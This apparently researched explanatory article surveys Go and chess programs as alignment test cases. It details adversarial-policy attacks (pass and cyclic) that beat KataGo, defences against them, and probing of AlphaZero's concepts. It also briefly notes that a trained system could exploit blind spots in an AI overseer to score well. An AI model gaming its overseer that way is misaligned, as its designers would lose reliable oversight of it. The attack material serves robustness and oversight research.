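# Superhuman game-playing AIs as test cases for AI alignment

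## Why researchers turned to Go and chess programs

Superhuman game-playing AIs play board games such as Go and chess better than the best humans. AI safety researchers use them as test cases for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A Go program is harmless, but researchers study it because people cannot reliably judge its decisions, and people may come to rely on AI systems with the same property for much more important decisions.

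A famous example dates from March 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who co-founded the company that built AlphaGo, recalls that professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

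Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask how anyone can evaluate decisions made by a superhuman model. Researchers usually test a machine-learning system by comparing its answers with answers known to be right, which human experts supply for many tasks. Once the system is better than the experts, a disagreement between them is only weak evidence that the system is wrong. In chess, a program's overall strength is easy to measure because anyone can see who won a game, but no human can reliably judge whether a particular move was an error.

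When this research began, there were few alternatives to game programs. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found hardly any superhuman systems outside games. The same year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that language models were still below human level at many tasks, while the Go program they studied was far above it. General models have since caught up considerably. Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the question is less hypothetical than it was. Game programs still have an advantage as test cases because their superiority is long established, precisely measured and undisputed.

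A game also settles part of the alignment problem in advance. The designers of a Go program want it to win, and the rules define winning exactly. The open questions are whether the program does what they want in every position, including kinds that were rare in training, and whether a weaker player could tell if it did not.

### The four programs

DeepMind, now part of Google, built AlphaGo. The program learned first from games between human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and it beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

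DeepMind's AlphaZero followed in 2017 and trained without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), played all three at a superhuman level within 24 hours of training. It lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on evaluation rules written and tuned by people. Although the same training method works for different games, *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

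Outsiders cannot buy or license AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's page *Leela Chess Zero*, so independent researchers mostly use open-source programs built on the same design. The main one for Go is KataGo. Its creator, David Wu, reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that he trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo became stronger than Facebook's comparable program, ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook had used. Crowdsourced training has since made KataGo much stronger.

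Leela Chess Zero, from 2018, serves the same purpose for chess. Stockfish developer Gary Linscott started it by adapting an open-source Go program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page.

### How the programs learn

Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so no program can examine them all. AlphaZero and its open-source relatives combine a neural network that quickly evaluates a position with a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to a human player's simulation.

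The network takes in a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move, which is high for moves that look good. The value is an estimate of how the game will end (in Go, the chance of winning). Researchers often speak of a policy network and a value network, although in these programs a single network usually produces both.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then improves on the network's first proposal. It builds up a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves that the search has already tried, until it arrives at a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and that evaluation feeds into the average for every move on the path that led there. At each fork, KataGo follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

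score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value found so far in the continuations of that move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

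Suppose the search has taken 100 steps from a position. It has tried move A 80 times, with P = 0.6 and an average value of 0.50, and move B only 4 times, with P = 0.05 and an average of 0.45. Move A scores about 0.58 and B scores 0.56, so the next step goes to A. But if deeper search lowers A's average to 0.45, B will have the higher score and the search will start to explore it. The search can therefore correct a bad initial estimate, provided that the network evaluates positions further down the tree accurately. If it misjudges those positions too, the search may have to go very deep to reveal the mistake.

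After a set number of search steps, the program either plays the move it tried most often or picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to how often it tried each move.

Training turns this into a loop. The program plays a complete game against itself, using search for both sides, and the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every position in the game there is now a record of the network's value v and policy p, of the search's preferences π (the share of its steps that went to each move), and of the eventual result. Training adjusts the network to reduce the following error, in the version that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaZero:

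error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large network weights

The first term is zero when the network predicts the result exactly. The second, a sum over all moves, gets smaller as the network gives more probability to the moves the search favored. So the network learns to predict the result of the game and to guess immediately what the search took hundreds of steps to work out. The next search starts from a better network and reaches better conclusions, which the network then learns to imitate.

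The games come from self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself. Gleave and colleagues explain that this gives the program an equally strong opponent at every stage, from random play to superhuman play. KataGo's original training run produced about 4.2 million such games. The program adds some random noise to its choices so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore, but the network still learns almost entirely from positions that arise when it plays itself.

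### Visits and playing strength

The usual measure of how much a program looks ahead is its number of visits, the search steps it spends on one move. Raising this number makes the same network much stronger. The table gives estimates for KataGo on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning roughly nine games out of ten. Wang and colleagues estimated the ratings for no search, 8 visits and 512 visits. The others follow from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which gives 3,877 as the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024.

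| Visits per move | KataGo network | Estimated Elo | Compared with human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2022 | 2,738 | a weak professional |
| 8 | 2022 | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 64 | December 2023 | 3,951 | just above the human record |
| 512 | 2022 | 4,500 | more than 600 points above the top player of the time |
| 4,096 | 2022 | about 5,120 | about 1,250 points above the human record |

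Tseng and colleagues therefore take 64 visits as the threshold for superhuman play by the later networks. Wang and colleagues had put it at about 128 for the 2022 network. At 4,096 visits, the margin, taken at face value, means that the best human on record would win fewer than one game in a thousand.

These figures are rough because KataGo has not played a long series of matches against world champions, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength indirectly. They began with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the strongest human, although 20 straight wins support a lower bound of only about 83% at the usual confidence level. They then used games between programs to compare KataGo with ELF OpenGo. The resulting estimate could be off by a few hundred points without changing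 the conclusion at 4,096 visits, but an error of that size would matter at 64 visits.

The estimates also describe ordinary play. In this research, "superhuman" means stronger than the best humans in normal games, but not necessarily in every position that could come up.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board.

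A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with the best play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The standard way to make a group live is to surround two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't fill either one first, because a stone placed there would have no liberties while the other eye was open. A player can sometimes save a group without two eyes by capturing one of the groups around it, and the outcome then depends on which side runs out of liberties first.

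Players seldom actually capture a dead group, because both can see what would happen. A strong player has to judge well in advance whether a group will live or die, which for a large group can mean considering much of the board at once. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player with more points wins. Humans agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Games between programs use automatic scoring instead.

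### Why Go looked like a favourable case

A system's average strength is different from its worst-case robustness, which is how well it does when someone is looking for its weaknesses. Image classifiers and language models were known to fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, but their limited ability could explain this. Earlier work had also trained programs to beat one particular opponent, but the opponents were simulated humanoid robots that performed below human level. As Tseng and colleagues observe, the robots may have lost simply because they were not very good.

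The Go program KataGo ordinarily plays far better than any human, so its failures can't be blamed on a general lack of skill. An attacker also has few options against it. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can make tiny changes all over the picture, whereas KataGo's opponent can only place a stone on a legal point or pass.

Go is also adversarial, so a program trained by self-play always trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can miss that strategy in games with loops like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that games such as Go contain fewer of these loops as the players get stronger. Tseng and colleagues add that defending against attacks reduces ordinary accuracy in many other domains, whereas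 in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is no basic conflict between defending against attacks and playing well.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. They acknowledged that this inference may not hold, because Go programs might be unusually weak in some way that other systems are not.

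### Three questions about the programs

Wang and colleagues showed that an attack could win more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo. This matters for alignment because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, many proposals for aligning a powerful system rely on a second AI to score its behaviour. If the second AI has blind spots, the system being trained can score well by exploiting them, without doing what its designers wanted.

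Chess is better than Go for studying whether people can understand superhuman AIs, because people have spent centuries naming its ideas. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose AlphaZero because it was superhuman and had never seen a human game. Researchers had already found recognisable human concepts inside some neural networks, but those networks had learned from human data, and none of the examples exceeded human performance. If AlphaZero had arrived at human concepts anyway, other capable systems probably would too. Otherwise, even a faithful explanation of its moves might mean little to a person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero knew things about chess that humans did not, and whether humans could learn them. Chess suits these questions because it is much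 easier to find out who is right about a chess position than about an open problem in science or medicine.

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker person or system can supervise a stronger one. Fluri and colleagues studied a modest version of this problem. A person who doesn't know the right evaluation of a chess position can still tell when two evaluations contradict each other, for instance when a program rates a position and its exact mirror image differently. At least one of the two evaluations must then be wrong, and a beginner who knows the rules can see this.

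## Attacks on Go programs and attempts to defend them

The program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games learned Go almost entirely by playing against KataGo. Wang and colleagues call it the adversary and KataGo the victim. The victim was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. The researchers did not let the adversary use the numbers inside KataGo's network, but the adversary could run the network on any position and see which moves it favoured. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access.

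The adversary trained much as KataGo had, with a few changes. It learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. In ordinary self-play training, a program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network, so it favoured moves that worked against KataGo, even if any other opponent would have punished them. This method ignores KataGo's own search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating that search in full, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

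The adversary's network started out random and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against an early version that did not search. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version, the researchers raised KataGo's visits in stages, eventually to 131,072 per move.

### The pass attack

The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the automatic scoring rules for computer Go, an area counts for a player only if no opposing stones remain in it. KataGo therefore got no points for the areas that still contained the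 adversary's stones, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

Passing was a real blunder because KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was playing by them, although human players would have removed those stones as dead and given KataGo the win. The attack was still narrow. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full.

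Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a further move could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. When they repeated the whole attack on the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Training the second adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. The adversary builds a small living group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary loosely surrounds from outside and starts to deprive of liberties. For much of this time KataGo could save the ring, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

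With 600 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million. With so few games, the last figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Using 10 million visits is also far from practical, since it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search is a poor remedy because the capture comes many moves later, and the network rates most of the positions leading to it as safe.

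Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Unlike a normal program, the adversary did not improve when it searched beyond 600 visits.

The weakness is not specific to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Even 3.5% is a high rate for a program that loses to weak amateurs. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, a member of Wang's team said that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world.

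People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked, independently run KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

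Around the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind attacked their own Go programs in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained two versions of AlphaZero and an adversary for each, again using the victim's network to predict its replies. With both versions using 800 search steps per move, the stronger one won about 77% of games against the other but lost about 40% to its adversary, compared with 20% for the weaker one. So the program that wins head-to-head can be easier to exploit. When the team raised the victim's search in stages during training, the adversary won around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 steps. They estimate that this AlphaZero was at least as good as a top-200 professional, so it may not have been superhuman.

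### Why rings might confuse a Go program

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the same 2023 discussion. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board, so information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result on to the other.

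To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a long chain of stones has six liberties. One stone in the middle has none of its own, but there are two along the chain to its left and four to its right. It receives a 2 from the left and a 4 from the right, which add up to the correct total of 6. Now suppose the chain bends round until its ends join, still with six liberties. The count arriving from each side has come all the way round the ring and includes all six liberties, so the stone gets 12. If the opposing group outside has eight liberties, the ring will run out of liberties first and be captured, but the network's count puts it comfortably ahead.

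A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play rarely rewards it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no problems.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. His best evidence was that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. The activity was much the same up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. This suggests that the network reacts to the ring itself, but does not show that it is double-counting liberties.

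### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But after further training against the defended version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

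*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al.) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did, with the original attack in the first row for comparison. The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one was built on.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo or other victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
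|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
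| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cheaper adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cheaper adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the gift attack, which relies on the rule against repeating board positions rather than on a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids that move because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary takes the key point instead, which revives a dead group of its stones. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the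 rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more, unlike the best cyclic attacks.

KataGo's developer added positions from both December 2023 attacks to the training games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that makes KataGo form a larger, elongated ring. This adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, a thousand times the number they set as the threshold for superhuman play.

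For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary, a far higher share than in KataGo's official training. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it had not forgotten its earlier training. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with a ring around an unusually small inner group. To a human, these rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to deal with.

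The defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network beat the nine-round version in 66% of games. This way of training caused the trade-off, which may be avoidable in Go.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can draw on information from any other within a single layer. If Wu's explanation were complete, this change should have helped a great deal. They trained the new program entirely on games against itself, and estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

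Training the adversary for that attack took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer program, which had received only a small fraction of KataGo's training. Most of the adversary's compute went into its original version, however, and retraining it took less compute than training the transformer program.

### What remains of Wu's explanation

The transformer result shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Wu could still be right about KataGo, since two kinds of network could misjudge rings for different reasons. The other half of his explanation, that large rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn about them, applies equally to the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program gains little from exploring unusual positions when its only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions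 the same way. But rarity can't fully explain the weakness either, since KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after training on many examples.

The type of network may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%. This is a large improvement, but the adversary was an old one that had never trained against either network, and KataGo's other defences also looked good by that test.

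### What the defences did achieve

During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust by training on a large enough collection of attacks, if researchers can find a faster way to generate them. The program could also be made to learn more from each example, so that learning about one ring would protect it against others.

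The defences also increased the computation needed for an attack. The original adversary took about 2,200 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor. The one that beat the May 2024 network took about 3,700 in total, and the final adversary of the nine rounds took about 7,300. The adversary in the table that needed less computation took about 1,400 days, but it stopped improving with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits once it could beat it at fewer visits. An attacker with limited computation would therefore struggle to beat a defended program that searches deeply.

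It is unclear how well the newest KataGo networks would withstand cyclic attacks. The project announced stronger and larger networks in March and April 2026, but its training notes don't mention these attacks or any new defence against them. The latest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and no one seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against the 2026 networks. Greater strength and more training on ring positions had not removed the weakness by 2024, so it would be unwise to assume that it has gone.

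### Is any of this surprising?

Some specialists were unimpressed because theorists already knew that ordinary self-play can produce an exploitable program. They are right about that, but the theory implies only that such flaws may exist, not that finding one would take a small fraction of KataGo's training compute, that a person could learn to exploit it, or that the flaw would remain after more than a year of training against it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses.

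The objection does limit how far the results generalize. All the programs in these experiments learned by AlphaZero-style self-play or from similar networks and human games, and other training methods might do better. One option is to train against a population of different opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II. Another is to use methods designed to approach unexploitable play. A program using one such method has beaten professional poker players, and a related method works for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Neither Wang's nor Tseng's team tried these methods on Go, so it is unknown whether they would prevent cyclic attacks.

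Another complaint is that the contest was unfair. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compared it to querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. No human opponent would agree to this, but anyone can copy and freeze an open-source program like KataGo. An attacker also doesn't need such access to every target. Pelrine had never queried the bot he beat on the public server. He had learned a general strategy that he could adapt to new positions, rather than a memorised sequence of moves.

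The complaint is stronger when outsiders can't copy the system and its owner limits queries or keeps updating it. Timbers and colleagues accept that ordinary playing strength may matter more if attackers can't probe a system. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning, but did not test this.

### Whether "superhuman" still fits

The title of the 2023 blog post takes a side in a dispute over whether to call these programs superhuman. The post argues that a player who loses to well-prepared humans isn't superhuman, even if the humans prepared with a computer, since chess players do that too. A critic replied that the credit belonged to the expensive program that had found the strategy. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of attacks, says his team now prefers "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong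 Go programs "superhuman on average", but not in the worst cases.

Tseng and colleagues offer a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. It supposes that an all-knowing observer can hand control to an ordinary competent player at any point in a game. If that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program, the program is not human-robust. KataGo fails this test in cyclic positions because a person who took over in time would save the ring. None of the three defences produced a program that passes.

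## What chess networks have learned

People discovered KataGo's trouble with rings only because attackers made it lose. Ideally, researchers would find such flaws by examining a network directly, but to do that they need to relate its internal activity to ideas people understand. They have tried this mostly with chess. In a 2022 study, McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for human concepts, although it was trained without human games.

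### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, or 16,384 in total. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total comes as close as possible to the value of some concept. If the probe also works on positions that weren't used to choose the weights, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily accessible form.

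The concepts had to be computable so that a program could label thousands of positions. McGrath and colleagues took many of them from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation has separate scores for material (the pieces each side has), king safety, mobility, threats and so on. They wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games and tested it on another 30,000.

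Stockfish's total score, its overall judgement of which side is better off, was one of the most complex concepts. For each position, Stockfish's formula gave a score c. The researchers then ran AlphaZero's network on the same position and recorded the activations z at one layer, for instance the tenth. Leaving the network itself unchanged, they looked for the weights w and constant b that minimised

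average of (w·z + b − c)² + a penalty on large weights

The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which limits how much the probe can work out for itself. The researchers measured its accuracy on the test positions as

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average score)

A probe's r² is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. McGrath and colleagues tested probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's million training steps. Before about 16,000 steps, probes could hardly read the score at any layer. After 64,000 steps, the r² at the tenth layer was above 0.75. For most concepts, probes also did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training made the information accessible.

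Probes were good at detecting whether the player to move could capture the opposing queen, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. They did badly on many concepts that involve pawns, and no better than guessing on a few concepts. These results don't show that AlphaZero ignores pawns, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, and the penalty makes it hard for a probe to combine information from many squares.

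Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps. To see how these concepts related to AlphaZero's own judgement, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the output of its value network from a few of Stockfish's scores. Material and space helped the prediction after only 2,000 steps, whereas king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the weights approached the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen, after 128,000 steps.

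Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions, while the version from 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid grasp of it. In his view, later versions mainly improved at judging king safety and which attacks would succeed. His account matches the order in which the concepts began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations.

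Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and McGrath and colleagues had successive versions of AlphaZero play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The differences are small but in the direction Kramnik expected, and the team treats them as circumstantial evidence.

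AlphaZero started training with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed them down. In the earliest recorded human games, by contrast, almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players came to use a wider range of first moves over the following centuries.

### The limits of probes

A successful probe shows only that a network's activations correlate with a concept. The probe could also succeed if the network represented something that usually accompanies the concept. As a hypothetical example, a probe for king safety might be detecting the number of pawns near the king.

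A network does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. Stockfish's score for material imbalance, which depends on the combination of pieces each side has, was readable from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the network's moves change. McGrath and colleagues warn that the altered activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces.

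The test positions came from the same database as the positions used to fit the probes, so the probes' success shows only that the correlation holds in new positions of a familiar kind. It may not hold in the strange positions that an attacker would look for.

A probe's errors can be hard to interpret. The team looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them it was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays out such exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the capture. The apparent mistakes probably reflected a real difference between the programs.

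### Looking for concepts that people lack

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to search for others in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of their 2023 study. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The ideas that matter in these positions are probably ones AlphaZero learned late.

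For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search had chosen and some worse ones that it had rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights that gives the activations a higher weighted total along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Many lists can do this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard methods reliably find the best solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations are (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so they separate the two lines using only the second activation.

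The method produced many vectors, and Schut and colleagues filtered out those they could not teach to an early version of AlphaZero. For each vector, they found positions that fitted it and chose a student version that agreed with the final version's preferred move in less than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A vector counted as teachable if its positions helped the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

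The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, even though the boards were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect, since an idea could be missing from a sample of grandmaster games because it is rarely useful.

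Four grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without any description of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

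| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

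The study describes no control group of players who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance, despite the random allocation, or the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they doubt that players this experienced would need prompting to look for unusual ideas. They call the result a proof of concept. The result does not show whether the players did better in real games.

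It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero uses these particular vectors when it chooses a move. In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues tested the method on strategic themes that people already knew. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when they shifted its activations in the direction of that theme's vector. Vectors found this way can therefore affect its play, at least when they represent familiar ideas.

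### Look-ahead in Leela, and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero's newer networks are transformers. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported that one of them looks ahead internally, even when it chooses a move without search. They studied puzzles that the network solved and that were hard to judge without thinking about later moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe and repeat Jenner and colleagues' three tests in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

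In one test, the experimenters changed the network's answer by altering the board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board. The network's preference for the correct move often fell sharply when they copied the square where the player's second move would land. In another test, they cut a single connection that carries information from that square to the destination of the first move, which also had an unusually large effect. Finally, probes could predict the second move from the network's activations with up to 90% accuracy. The first two tests are stronger evidence than probes alone because they show that the network's choice depends on information about the second move.

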